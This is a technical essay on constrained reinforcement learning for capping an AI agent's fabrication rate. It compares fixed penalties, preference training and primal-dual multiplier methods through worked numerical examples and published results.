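*Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the duality gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded, Slater's condition holds and the policy can be any rule that assigns probabilities to actions in each state. The proof is for discounted problems, where the reward and cost at step t are multiplied by γ^t for some γ below 1. If γ is 0.99, a fabrication at step 50 counts about 0.6 times as much as one at the start, so the discounted cost is not quite a fabrication rate. For total costs without this discount, *Constrained Markov decision processes with total cost criteria* (Altman, 1998) had already shown that the linear program and its dual have no gap, under technical conditions.

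Paternain and colleagues' proof uses the fact that a mixture of two policies' occupancy measures is itself the occupancy measure of some policy. Suppose the best policy under a 2% fabrication budget has a utility of 0.40 and the best under a 10% budget has a utility of 0.60. Mixing their occupancy measures equally gives a policy with a fabrication rate of 6% and a utility of 0.50, so the best policy under a 6% budget has a utility of at least 0.50. The curve of best utility against budget therefore never falls below a straight line between two of its points. At any budget that satisfies Slater's condition, some straight line touches the curve and never passes below it. The slope of this line is the optimal multiplier, which sets the penalty on fabrication.

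The result also holds when training includes a penalty for moving away from a reference model, as it usually does for language models. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) assumes that some policy is strictly within the limits and again obtains a zero gap.

### What changes with a neural network

These theorems allow any policy, but a neural network can represent only some. Paternain and colleagues call a network ε-universal if, for every possible policy, it can match the action probabilities in every state with a total difference of at most ε. They prove that the value of the network's dual problem is then below P* by at most

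(B_0 + λ_ε × B) × ε / (1 − γ),

where B_0 and B are bounds on the reward and cost of one step, and λ_ε is the optimal multiplier after the budget is tightened by Bε/(1 − γ). The possible loss shrinks as the network becomes more expressive.

The researchers tested this on a small grid, where an agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an unsafe bridge with 99% probability. The gap effectively vanished when a program found the exact best route for each multiplier. It shrank more slowly when the agent took one learning step at a time, and it grew when they merged neighbouring squares so the agent had to treat them alike.

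For a language model, the bound gives little reassurance. It is informative only if some policy can meet the tightened budget, which requires ε below 0.0005 when B = 1, γ = 0.99 and the budget is 5%. "Every possible policy" also includes one that answers every factual question correctly from memory, which no real model comes close to doing. The theorem therefore compares the network with this ideal policy, whereas the frontier depends on the facts the model has learned.

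A developer would rather know whether the gap is zero among the policies that the model can represent. Strong duality (the zero-gap result) does not establish this, because a network that can represent two policies may not be able to represent a mixture of them. The curve of utility against budget can therefore dip below the straight line between two of its points. A developer could reach the points on that line by keeping two models and choosing between them at random, as in the earlier calculation with two models from *The Reasoning Trap*.

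### The right multiplier can give the wrong policy

When the gap is zero, the optimal multiplier gives the correct value for the best utility, but training with it may not find the best policy. In the example with the repeated request, an invented answer earns 0.3 − 0.3 = 0 on average at the optimal multiplier, the same as abstaining. Every policy therefore maximizes L, including one that always fabricates. With a multiplier slightly below 0.3, always fabricating is best, and with one slightly above, always abstaining is best. No multiplier makes the policy that fabricates 5% of the time uniquely optimal.

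Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, found the same problem with an agent that moves between three places. It must spend at least a third of its time in each of two places and as much of the remaining time as possible in the third. Choosing among the available moves with equal probability solves this task. With most multipliers, the best response either stays permanently in one of the two required places or spends half its time in the third, and both violate a requirement. At the optimal multipliers, all policies tie. The researchers prove that the solution is always a best response to the optimal multipliers, but many other policies may be too. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (2020) compares this to rock-paper-scissors. Against an opponent who plays at random, every strategy breaks even on average, but only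 random play cannot be exploited.

The penalty for moving away from a reference model removes these ties. As Li, Ju and Shroff (2026), in *Provable Last-Iterate Convergence for Multi-Objective Safe LLM Alignment via Optimistic Primal-Dual*, show, each multiplier then has a single best response. Written with a cost, the probability of response y to prompt x is proportional to

π_ref(y|x) × exp((r(x, y) − λc(x, y)) / β),

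where π_ref is the reference model and β is the strength of the penalty. Among unrestricted policies, the best response to the optimal multiplier is now the solution.

How useful this is depends on β. Suppose the reference model invents an answer to the repeated request half the time. With β = 0.1, the fabrication rate falls from 95% to 5% as the multiplier rises from 0.006 to 0.594. With β = 0.001, the same fall happens as the multiplier rises from 0.297 to 0.303, so a tiny error in the multiplier could turn an agent that rarely fabricates into one that nearly always does. *Deliberative Searcher* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used the smaller value to train search agents under a constraint.

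### The average policy and the last one

Primal-dual methods, which alternate between improving the policy and adjusting the multiplier, produce a series of policies. *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) explains that the usual guarantee covers only a mixture that picks one policy from the series uniformly at random. After enough training, the mixture's utility is within a small error of the best, and its cost exceeds the budget by no more than that error. Any single policy may far exceed the budget. If training on the repeated request produces 95 policies that always abstain and five that always fabricate, the mixture has a fabrication rate of 5%, but the last policy has a rate of either 0% or 100%.

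Developers normally release the last policy. To use the mixture, they would have to store every version of the model and pick one at random. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues point out that the guarantee applies to an average of policies, not of parameters, so averaging the networks' weights is not a substitute. They propose giving the policy the current multiplier as an additional input and continuing to adjust the multiplier after training. The agent then meets the limits over a long period, though it may not meet them at any one time. For fabrication, this would require a detector that works on live requests, and some users would be using the agent while it fabricates freely.

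Other researchers have changed the training method so that the last policy has a guarantee of its own. Li and colleagues correct each update with a prediction of the next one, which damps the oscillation that otherwise prevents the policy from settling. They prove that the last policy converges to the best one if training can choose from all possible policies. For a neural network, they prove only that the last policy comes near the best one, and how near depends on estimation errors and on which policies the network can represent.

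Lu and colleagues add a bonus for randomness, which also removes ties, and a term that restrains the multiplier. Their method needs on the order of 1/ε^3.5 gradient calculations to bring the last policy within an error of ε, so halving the error takes about eleven times as many. Nine of the thirteen earlier results they list assume that an episode can begin in any state, which is not true of an agent whose episodes begin with a user's request. Their method does not need this assumption, but the proof covers only policies stored as tables and a simple class called log-linear policies, not large language models.

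### What the theorems take for granted

All these guarantees apply to the cost the training program receives, which for fabrication comes from a detector. If the detector misses a fifth of fabrications and raises no false alarms, an agent with a measured rate of 5% has a true rate of 6.25%. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, note that earlier work on a broad class of such problems typically assumes that the objective used in training is correct. They train the policy against the worst objective in a chosen set, but this protects only against errors that the set includes.

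The task distribution must also stay the same. In an ordinary Markov decision process, one policy can be best for every mix of starting states, but under a constraint the best policy can depend on the mix. *Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* gives an example in which a rewarding but costly action is available in only one of two states. If 60% of episodes start in that state, the best policy takes the action 67% of the time. If 80% do, it can take the action only 25% of the time. Similarly, an agent that fabricates on half of all unfulfillable requests meets a 5% fabrication budget when such requests make up 10% of the total, but not when they make up 20%.

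Finally, the optimization has to succeed. Paternain and colleagues assume that for every multiplier, reinforcement learning gets within a fixed distance of the highest possible value of L. Yin, Wang and colleagues cite strong duality to justify their training method, but they take only one GRPO step between adjustments of the multiplier and return the last policy. Strong duality does not imply that one step is enough, or that the last policy is within the limit. Even a large multiplier, like a fixed penalty, has no effect on requests where all of GRPO's sampled responses contain a fabrication.

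## Is a constraint more than a penalty whose weight adjusts itself?

At every step of a primal-dual method, the agent trains against an ordinary penalty on fabrication. The only difference from a fixed penalty is that the penalty's weight, called the multiplier, changes between steps. A small example with invented numbers shows how much this difference matters.

### The best policy within a budget

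Suppose an agent receives 100 requests. If it attempts them, the 50 easy ones succeed with probability 0.95, the 30 uncertain ones succeed with probability 0.6, and the 20 impossible ones never succeed. Every failed attempt counts as a fabrication, because the agent presents a wrong result as real. The budget is 5 fabrications per 100 requests, and all results below are averages.

An agent that attempts everything gets 47.5 + 18 + 0 = 65.5 requests right and fabricates on 2.5 + 12 + 20 = 34.5. To meet the budget, it should first decline the requests that yield the fewest correct answers per fabrication. Impossible requests yield none, uncertain requests 0.6 / 0.4 = 1.5, and easy requests 0.95 / 0.05 = 19.

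The best policy therefore attempts all 50 easy requests, which takes up 2.5 of the budget, and uses the other 2.5 on uncertain ones. Each uncertain attempt adds 0.4 fabrications, so the agent can attempt 2.5 / 0.4 = 6.25 of them. It gets 47.5 + 6.25 × 0.6 = 51.25 requests right.

The optimal multiplier is 1.5, which means that allowing one more fabrication would let the agent make 2.5 more uncertain attempts and get 1.5 more requests right. The multiplier depends on the budget. Tightening the budget from 5 fabrications to 2.5 loses only 3.75 correct answers, but tightening it from 2.5 to 0 loses the remaining 47.5, or 19 per fabrication avoided.

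The effect of the limit also depends on the denominator. Five fabrications in 56.25 attempts is 8.9% of attempted answers. If the limit were 5% of attempted answers, the agent could attempt only the easy requests.

### Chow's rule

Now suppose the developer uses a fixed penalty. A correct answer earns 1, an abstention earns 0 and a fabrication earns −λ. An attempt that succeeds with probability p earns p − λ(1 − p) on average, which is more than abstaining earns when

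p > λ / (1 + λ).

This is a special case of Chow's rule for declining to answer, from *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970). *Reinforcement Learning Done Right for Explicit Confidence Targets* (He, He and colleagues, 2026) derives the same threshold for language models and points out that each fixed penalty gives only one trade-off between accuracy and the share of questions answered.

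With λ = 1.5, the threshold is 1.5 / 2.5 = 0.6, which equals the success rate of the uncertain requests. Attempting one earns 0.6 − 1.5 × 0.4 = 0 on average, the same as abstaining. The agent can attempt any number of the 30, from none to all, so its fabrication rate can be anywhere from 2.5% to 14.5%. A slightly higher penalty gives 2.5% and a slightly lower one gives 14.5%, so no fixed penalty guarantees a rate of 5%.

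Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, show that three problems for a classifier that may abstain have the same kind of solution. The problems are minimizing total cost when each abstention has a fixed cost, answering as often as possible under a limit on the error rate among answers, and making as few errors as possible while answering a required share of cases. In all three, the classifier answers when the risk of error is below a threshold, abstains when it is above, and may need to choose at random when the two are equal. Any probability of answering at the threshold is equally good when abstention has a fixed cost, but a limit determines that probability, which is 6.25 / 30, or about 21%, in the example.

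*Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (Zahavy, O'Donoghue and colleagues, 2021) shows that, in problems that unfold over many steps, no fixed reward for each state and action can express a class of goals that includes constrained problems. A changing weight can do better on average. If the multiplier hovers around 1.5, the agent attempts all the uncertain requests in some periods and none in others, and its fabrication rate averages 5% if it attempts them about 21% of the time. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that if an agent keeps adjusting its multipliers, its average reward falls short of the best possible by at most ηB²/2, where η is the multipliers' step size and B bounds how far any constrained reward can be from its requirement.

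*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* notes that choosing at random raises questions of accountability, reproducibility and explanation. In the example, the agent could refuse only one of two users with equally uncertain requests, and it would be unable to give that user a reason.

### How much depends on the tie?

The example exaggerates the difficulty by giving 30 requests the same chance of success. Suppose their chances are instead spread evenly between 0.5 and 0.7. A fixed penalty of about 1.85 then makes the agent attempt only those above 0.65, and it fabricates on exactly 5% of all requests. A constraint would produce the same policy, and its only advantage would be that the developer wouldn't have to find the right penalty.

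As with the repeated request earlier, a penalty for moving away from a reference model also removes the tie. *Abstention as an Action Can Kill Both the Reward Gradient* (Che, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for a policy that can adjust its behavior on each prompt independently. Suppose the penalty for moving away has strength β = 0.01 and the reference model attempts half of the uncertain requests. The formula then gives a rate of 5% for a fabrication penalty of about 1.53, 14.3% for a penalty of 1.4, and 2.7% for a penalty of 1.6. A suitable fixed weight exists, but the developer has to find it quite precisely.

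A developer might be able to calculate the weight from the desired rate, and He and colleagues do something close to this. The user states an accuracy target p in the prompt, and training uses the penalty p / (1 − p), for which the answering threshold is also p. If every answer has at least an 80% chance of being right, the answers as a whole are at least 80% accurate.

However, this rule is stricter than a limit on the average. In the example, an 80% target gives a penalty of 4, so the agent attempts only the easy requests and gets 47.5 of 50 right, or 95%. If it also attempted the uncertain ones, it would get 65.5 of 80 right, or 82%, which still meets the target.

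How well the rule works also depends on the agent's training. He et al. trained one model to respond to different targets and averaged its results over eight benchmarks. As the target rose from 0.1 to 0.9, the share of questions the model declined rose from about 19% to 49%, and its accuracy on the questions it answered rose from about 68% to 81%. The model responded to the target, but at 0.9 its accuracy was still about nine points below it.

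### When the agent improves

The difference between a fixed weight and a fixed rate matters most when the agent changes, as it does during capability training. Suppose training raises the success rate on uncertain requests from 0.6 to 0.8. With the penalty still at 1.5, the agent now attempts all of them. It gets 47.5 + 24 = 71.5 requests right and fabricates on 2.5 + 6 = 8.5.

The same thing happens at any fixed penalty between 1.5 and 4. Such a penalty kept the fabrication rate at 2.5% before the improvement, well within the budget, but afterwards the rate is 8.5%. Although the agent has become more reliable on every uncertain request, it fabricates more than three times as often because more requests are now worth attempting.

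Under the constraint, the multiplier rises to 0.8 / 0.2 = 4. The agent can make 2.5 / 0.2 = 12.5 uncertain attempts within the limit, so it gets 57.5 requests right and fabricates on 5. Compared with the fixed penalty, it gets 14 fewer requests right and fabricates on 3.5 fewer. It therefore gives up 14 / 3.5 = 4 correct responses for each fabrication it avoids, which equals the multiplier.

Whether this exchange is good depends on why the developer wanted a limit. If a fabrication does as much harm as 1.5 correct answers do good, the fixed penalty gives a net value of 71.5 − 1.5 × 8.5 = 58.75, compared with 57.5 − 1.5 × 5 = 50 for the constraint. A developer who knows the harm of a fabrication in these terms should use the penalty and accept the resulting rate, but one who has promised users a rate of no more than 5% needs the constraint.

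### What a better sense of its limits is worth

The original agent succeeds on 60% of uncertain requests. Suppose it gets no better at the tasks but learns to separate these requests into 15 on which it always succeeds and 15 on which it succeeds 20% of the time. Its average success rate is still 60%.

Within the same budget, the agent now attempts the 50 easy requests and the 15 certain ones, which gives 62.5 correct answers and 2.5 fabrications. The budget allows 2.5 more fabrications, so the agent can also attempt 2.5 / 0.8 = 3.125 of the difficult requests, which adds 0.625 correct answers. The total is about 63.1 correct answers, up from 51.25.

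| Agent | Correct when it attempts everything | Correct within the 5% budget | Multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 65.5 | 51.25 | 1.5 |
| Better at uncertain requests | 71.5 | 57.5 | 4 |
| Better at telling requests apart | 65.5 | 63.1 | 0.25 |

An agent that can tell its requests apart gains almost twice as much within the budget as one that is only better at the tasks. A test that counts correct answers and gives no credit for abstaining would miss this gain, because both versions of the original agent get 65.5 when they attempt everything. The multiplier also falls to 0.25, so loosening the limit slightly would now add little to the score.

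A constraint selects a point on the agent's frontier. The frontier itself moves when the agent becomes more skilled or learns more about its own limits. No choice of multiplier could have raised the original agent's utility from 51.25 to 63.1 at a 5% fabrication rate, because 51.25 was already the best it could do with what it knew. Teaching an agent its limits can therefore lower fabrication with little or no loss of utility, whether or not a constraint is used.

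The agent doesn't need to know its exact chance of success. *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification* (2020) points out that Chow's rule depends only on which side of the threshold the chance falls. If the threshold is 0.8, chances of 0.88 and 0.96 lead to the same decision. Under a constraint, though, the threshold moves with the multiplier, so the agent must be able to rank its requests by chance of success. Franc and colleagues prove that a score that ranks cases correctly by risk is enough to build the best strategy for all three of their problems.

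An agent that ranked requests badly would use its budget on the wrong ones. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that Chow's rule no longer gives the best trade-off when the estimated probabilities contain errors. If the detector measures fabrications correctly, a constrained agent that misjudges its chances could still meet the 5% limit, but it would get fewer requests right than it could have.

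### Why preference pairs do not set a rate

The DPO loss contains no target fabrication rate. Ordinary DPO also doesn't measure how often the model fabricates in its own responses, so the loss can't adjust when that rate is too high.

A rate still results. Treat every attempt at an uncertain request as one response and every abstention as another, and suppose annotators prefer the attempt whenever it succeeds. Then 60% of the pairs favour attempting. DPO reaches its lowest loss when

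σ( β × [Δ(attempt) − Δ(abstain)] ) = 0.6,

with Δ and β as in the DPO loss given earlier. If the reference model attempts half of these requests and β is 0.1, the trained model attempts 98% of them. Assuming that it also attempts every easy request and no impossible one, its fabrication rate is 14.3%.

The developer could get 5% by changing the data so that only 46.7% of the pairs favour attempting. But the 46.7% depends on β, the reference model and the agent's success rate, and the developer would have to find it by trial and error, as with a penalty's weight.

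| Method | What the developer sets | Original agent | Once uncertain requests succeed 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed penalty | Weight of 1.5 | 47.5 to 65.5 correct, 2.5% to 14.5% fabricated | 71.5 correct, 8.5% fabricated |
| Preference pairs | 60% of pairs favour attempting, β = 0.1 | 65.2 correct, 14.3% fabricated | 71.1 correct, 8.4% fabricated |
| Constraint | Budget of 5% | 51.25 correct, 5% fabricated | 57.5 correct, 5% fabricated |

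### Adding a multiplier to DPO

Du and colleagues combine preference pairs with a constraint in primal-dual DPO. Annotators choose the more helpful response in one set of pairs and the more harmful response in another. The method is meant to maximize r − λc, where r is a helpfulness score, c is a harm score and λ is the multiplier. Ordinary DPO cannot do this directly because no annotator has compared responses by r − λc.

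The method begins by training a helpful model, π_r, with ordinary DPO on the first set. For any prompt, the best model π for r − λc and the helpful model satisfy

r − λc = β log(π / π_ref) + constant

r = β log(π_r / π_ref) + constant.

Subtracting the first line from the second and dividing by λ gives c = −(β/λ) log(π / π_r) + constant. The cost score can therefore be written in terms of the two models, without training a separate model to predict it. Putting this expression into the formula for the probability that annotators call one response more harmful gives the loss

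−log σ( (β/λ) × [log(π/π_r)(safer) − log(π/π_r)(more harmful)] ).

This is the DPO loss on the harm pairs, with the helpful model as the reference model and β/λ in place of β. A larger multiplier λ lets the trained model move further from the helpful one to avoid harm.

For a fixed λ, this is only a penalty. The constraint enters in the next step, when the model generates new responses and annotators judge whether each one is safe. If the estimated average cost is above the limit, λ rises, and if it is below, λ falls. Training then starts again with the new λ. Unlike ordinary DPO, the method has to sample from the model and collect new judgments.

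Du and colleagues prove that after K rounds, both the loss of utility and the violation of the limit are small. One part of each error shrinks in proportion to 1/√K. The rest shrinks when there are more safety judgments and when the preference data better cover the responses the models produce. A second version of the method collects new preference pairs during training, so it does not depend on how well the original data cover those responses.

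The proof assumes Slater's condition, a known upper bound on the multiplier, and annotators whose choices follow a standard statistical model. It applies to a model picked at random from the K rounds. Du and colleagues leave policies with limited parameters, such as neural networks, to future work.

Their limit also applies to the average cost of responses, not to the rate of unsafe ones. Three responses with a cost of 2 and one with a cost of −6 average 0 and meet a limit of 0, although annotators would call each of the first three unsafe 88% of the time. To limit fabrication to 5%, the developer would need to assign a cost of 1 to each response that contains a fabrication and 0 to every other response.

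The experiments provide little evidence about the adaptive multiplier. The main models, trained from a 7-billion-parameter chatbot, use fixed multipliers of 1, 2, 3 and 4, so their training is a penalty method. Only one version adjusts the multiplier, starting from the model trained with λ = 2 and running for 20 steps, with an existing cost model in place of annotators.

The adaptive version was very sensitive to the threshold. When Du and colleagues raised it from 1.495 to 1.5, the helpfulness score rose from −10.0 to −4.3 and harmlessness fell from −3.0 to −4.5. They report that the adaptive version improves considerably on the λ = 2 model. But in their appendix, a model with a fixed multiplier of 3 scored 0.1 for helpfulness and 10.6 for harmlessness on the same test set, with the same scoring models. Both scores are better than the adaptive version's at three of the four thresholds they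 list. At the loosest threshold, 1.6, the adaptive version scored higher for helpfulness (1.7) but far lower for harmlessness (−5.6). The experiments measured helpfulness and harm, not fabrication, so they do not show whether the method could hold a fabrication rate at 5%.

### The case for stating a rate

The best practical argument for constraints is that a developer usually knows what fabrication rate is acceptable but not what penalty weight will produce it. *Position* (Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien, 2025) makes this argument for deep learning in general. It describes a fixed penalty as a primal-dual method whose multiplier has a step size of zero. It argues that a badly chosen penalty weight changes the problem being solved, whereas a badly chosen step size only means solving the intended problem poorly.

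They tested this on a classifier that had to give one class an average predicted probability of at least 70%. They tried 20 values spanning six orders of magnitude, first as fixed penalties and then as step sizes for the multiplier. No penalty brought the average within one percentage point of the target. The 14 smallest left it at 54% or below, and the six largest raised it to at least 75%. Fifteen of the step sizes hit the target, and the five smallest failed because the multiplier grew too slowly. The constrained classifier was 84% accurate at the target, compared with 74% for the fixed-penalty classifier that met the requirement most narrowly.

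The comparison slightly favors constraints, since the usable penalties probably lie between two of the values tested, as Ramirez and colleagues acknowledge. A developer searching for a penalty would also narrow the range step by step. Such a search took seven training runs in their example, where half of a network's parameters had to be set to zero. A constrained method can do it in one, which matters considerably when each run trains a large agent. Adjusting the multiplier added less than 2% to the time of a run.

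Adjusting penalty weights automatically saves more searching when there are more limits. Roy, Girgis and colleagues (2021), in *Direct Behavior Specification via Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, trained a simulated agent of the kind used in video games to reach a goal while looking at a marker 90% of the time. The agent met this requirement with all seven penalty weights they tried, and with many of them it also performed well. When it also had to stay off lava 99% of the time, only two of 49 combinations of weights produced an agent that met both requirements and performed well. With a third requirement, none of 343 combinations produced an agent that met all three and performed well.

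A single limit on fabrication is closer to the easy case. But a developer might want separate limits for invented tools, invented results and unwarranted actions, which would mean finding three weights. Roy and colleagues also recommend costs of 0 or 1, as with fabrication here, because the limit is then a frequency that anyone can understand.

A stated rate is also easier to check than a penalty weight. Ramirez and colleagues note that lowering a penalty relaxes a requirement just as raising a limit does, but can pass for routine tuning. If the developer has announced a 5% budget, others can measure whether the agent meets it, and they can see if the developer raises it to 8%.

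A self-adjusting weight would not provide these advantages without a stated rate. *To Answer or to Abstain* (2026) trains search agents with a reward for abstaining that changes from batch to batch, but the change depends on whether the agent abstains more often than its estimated success rates would suggest. In the example with 100 requests, those success rates would suggest abstaining on about a third. An agent that abstained that often, and on the right requests, would fabricate on about 9% of all requests, even though the developer never chose that rate.

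A self-adjusting weight also doesn't always settle. Ramirez and colleagues give a simple problem where every fixed penalty leads to one of two extremes, although the best solution lies between them. The basic primal-dual update also fails to converge on that solution, and they had to damp the multiplier's movements to reach it. They recommend penalties for preferences a developer is willing to trade against performance, and constraints only for non-negotiable requirements.

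## How do primal-dual methods enforce a limit, and how often do they break it?

Robots trained with primal-dual methods have usually finished near their limits, but many exceeded them repeatedly during training, mainly because the multiplier rises only when a robot is over its limit.

### One training step

Suppose a developer limits fabrication to 5% of episodes, so d = 0.05, and the multiplier λ currently stands at 1.5. One training step then goes as follows:

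1. The agent attempts a batch of tasks, for instance 1,000 episodes.
2. The program gives each episode a reward r and a cost c, which is 1 if the detector finds a fabrication and 0 otherwise. If it finds fabrications in 90 episodes, the measured rate is 9%.
3. The program updates the policy by reinforcement learning, with r − λc as the reward. A fabrication therefore loses 1.5.
4. The program sets λ to max(0, λ + η × (measured rate − d)), where η is a step size. With η = 0.1, the new multiplier is 1.5 + 0.1 × 0.04 = 1.504.

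A single step hardly changes the agent's reward for fabricating. If the rate stayed at 9%, the multiplier would take 250 steps to rise by 1. Taking the maximum with 0 keeps the multiplier from going negative, which would reward fabrication.

*SafeDojo* (2026) uses the same rule to train robot arms inside a video model that predicts the results of their movements. It sets a limit of 0.2 on the predicted collision cost and updates the multiplier with a step size of 0.05. Since the cost lies between 0 and 1, one update can raise the multiplier by at most 0.05 × (1 − 0.2) = 0.04.

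The step size needed to update the multiplier depends on the scale of the rewards. Stooke, Achiam and Abbeel point out in *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) that scaling all rewards by 10 also scales the optimal multiplier by 10. The step size must then grow tenfold for training to proceed as before. The balance between rewards and costs can also shift during a run, so a step size that works early may be too small later.

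### Adding or multiplying

The rule in step 4 is additive, because the change in λ depends only on how far the rate is from the budget. A multiplicative rule changes λ by a percentage instead:

λ ← λ × exp(η × (measured rate − d)).

With η = 0.1 and a rate four points over budget, the multiplicative rule raises a multiplier of 1.5 by about 0.006 and a multiplier of 15 by about 0.06. It therefore responds faster when the agent needs a heavy penalty, but very slowly when λ is small. If λ has drifted down to 0.001 while the rate stayed within budget for a long period, it needs about 1,800 steps at the same excess to return to 1.5. The additive rule would need 375 steps to reach 1.5 from zero. The multiplicative rule can never move λ away from zero, so the developer must start λ above zero.

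*Constrained Group Relative Policy Optimization* (Girgis, de Schaetzen and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method. It assigns a separate number z to the reward and to each constraint, then weights each by exp(z) divided by the sum of all the exponentials. With a single constraint, the ratio of the cost's weight to the reward's weight is exp(z_cost − z_reward), so adding to z_cost multiplies this ratio. Because the weights sum to 1, a constraint can dominate the update without making it enormous. Stooke and colleagues get the same effect with an additive multiplier by dividing r − λc by 1 + λ.

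### Why the rate overshoots

Under the additive rule, the multiplier is a running total of past excesses, unless it has been cut off at zero. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares this to integral control, an engineering method that responds to accumulated error. In Stooke and colleagues' plots for a simulated robot, the cost and the multiplier both rose and fell throughout training, with the multiplier a quarter of a cycle behind the cost.

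An example with invented numbers shows how such a cycle arises. Suppose the fabrication rate rises by 0.1 percentage points per step for each unit the multiplier is too low, and falls by the same amount for each unit it is too high. Let η be 0.1. The fabrication rate starts at exactly 5%, but the multiplier starts 0.5 too low.

The fabrication rate climbs to about 10% by step 157. The multiplier has reached the right value by then, but it keeps rising because the rate is still above the budget. By step 314 the rate is back at the 5% budget and the multiplier is 0.5 too high. The rate then falls to about 0% by step 471, when the agent is needlessly cautious. It returns to 5% by step 628, and the cycle starts again.

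Quadrupling the step size would halve the length of this cycle and lower its peak to 7.5%. When Stooke and colleagues raised the step size for a simulated four-legged robot, its cost oscillations also became shorter and smaller, and eventually disappeared. But at the largest step sizes the robot earned less reward, because the multiplier jumped between extremes and interrupted its learning.

Yu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, analyze the extreme case, in which the program moves the multiplier λ all the way to its best value for the current policy. The usual objective is linear in λ, so the best value is the maximum allowed when the cost is over budget and zero when it is under. They use a different objective to avoid switching between the two.

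The problem is worse because the policy lags behind λ. The agent takes only a small learning step at each value of λ, so its behavior partly reflects earlier values. *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a cycle of too little penalty followed by severe overshooting, and calls this instability a widely recognized problem even with a single multiplier.

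### Better ways to set the multiplier

One response is to train the parts at different speeds. *Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* (Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor, 2018) subtracts λc from the reward at every step and trains a second network to predict the total penalized reward. This network learns fastest, the policy learns more slowly, and the multiplier λ changes slowest, so the policy can nearly settle before λ has moved far.

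They prove that training then converges to a policy within the limit, under several conditions. One is that some small change to any policy that breaks the limit must bring it closer to the limit, because otherwise training could get stuck there. The proof does not guarantee that the final policy is the best one within the limit. Stooke and colleagues also note that if the multiplier adjusts slowly, many policies may break the limit before the penalty takes full effect.

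*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) calculates a new multiplier for every update instead of keeping a running total. The method predicts how small changes to the policy would affect reward and cost, then looks for the change that adds the most reward while keeping the predicted cost within the budget and the new policy within an allowed distance of the old one, called the trust region. If the estimated cost is still too high, the method shortens the step. If no allowed step would meet the limit, it works only on reducing cost.

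Achiam and colleagues prove that the discounted cost after an update is at most

d + √(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²,

where δ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor and ε is the largest effect of the new policy's choice of action on expected cost in any state. With γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, the permitted excess is about 1,400ε. Even an ε of 0.001 would allow an excess of 1.4, while a fabrication rate can never exceed 1. The theorem therefore says nothing useful about a 5% limit at these settings.

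In their own experiments, the method kept simulated robots close to their limits. *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Ray, Achiam and Amodei, 2019) introduced Safety Gym, a set of simulated tasks in which robots earn rewards for reaching goals and incur costs for touching hazards. But the paper found that the method performed poorly on these tasks compared with methods that learn a multiplier.

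Stooke and colleagues kept the running total and added two terms from the PID controllers (proportional-integral-derivative controllers) common in industry:

λ = max(0, K_P × current excess + K_I × total excess + K_D × latest increase in cost).

K_I corresponds to η. The first term responds immediately to an excess and disappears when the excess does. The last term responds to a rising cost, even below the limit, and is zero when the cost falls. In the invented example, with K_P set to 20, an excess of five percentage points would immediately add 1 to the multiplier. The rate would then peak at about 6.8% instead of 10%, and return to 5% without falling below it.

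In four Safety Gym tasks, adding the proportional term reduced total violations at all but the largest step sizes. In the task studied most closely, it also allowed higher reward for the same amount of violation. But *Saute RL* (2022) found no significant difference between PID control and a plain multiplier on its own tasks, even after considerable tuning.

Researchers were still refining these controllers in 2026. *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods* (2026) estimates the combined disturbances that drive the cost and compensates for them. It treats the plain and PID rules as special cases. In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) add an extra penalty only while the agent is over budget. The penalty is smaller when the cost responds more strongly to changes in the policy, because a large correction could then overshoot. They report faster recovery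 from violations than with earlier methods.

Other methods aim to make the last policy settle, such as the optimistic update of Li, Ju and Shroff described earlier. A common version of this update adds the latest change in the excess to the excess itself before multiplying by η. Over many steps, these changes add up to η times the current excess, so they act as a weak proportional term. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu and colleagues instead penalize large moves by either side in problems where alternating updates can cycle. Their objectives are more irregular than the usual one for a multiplier, so their result does not directly show that this penalty helps with a fabrication limit.

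### Violations during training and in the final policy

Earlier examples showed that a run can average 5%, or end below 5%, even though some of its policies far exceed the limit. How well a method appears to work therefore depends on whether researchers measure the average, the final policy, or every policy in the run.

Ray and colleagues recommend reporting the final policy's performance and cost, and the average cost over training. *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024) observes that many benchmarks compare only the final policies. Stooke and colleagues add up the amount by which cost exceeds the limit at every update, without subtracting anything for periods below the limit. Belouadah and colleagues also measure how often the agent breaks the limit and how long it takes to recover.

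Tessler and colleagues set a 25% limit on the average torque that six simulated robots applied to their joints, and compared the final policies with ones from training that ignored torque.

| Robot | Torque without limit | Torque with 25% limit | Reward without limit | Reward with limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 30.4% | 24.0% | 94 | 73 |
| Walker | 24.6% | 25.2% | 3,364 | 592 |
| Hopper | 31.5% | 26.0% | 2,611 | 1,139 |
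| Humanoid | 28.6% | 24.3% | 617 | 606 |
| Half-cheetah | 37.8% | 26.7% | 2,990 | 1,547 |
| Ant | 36.7% | 15.2% | 1,313 | 1,032 |

Three of the six constrained robots finished over the limit, by 0.2 to 1.7 points. The ant finished almost ten points below the limit and may have given up reward unnecessarily. The walker shows most clearly that staying within a limit is separate from earning high reward. When trained without the constraint, it met the limit and earned more than five times as much reward as it did with the constraint, so the constrained run missed a much better policy that the limit allowed.

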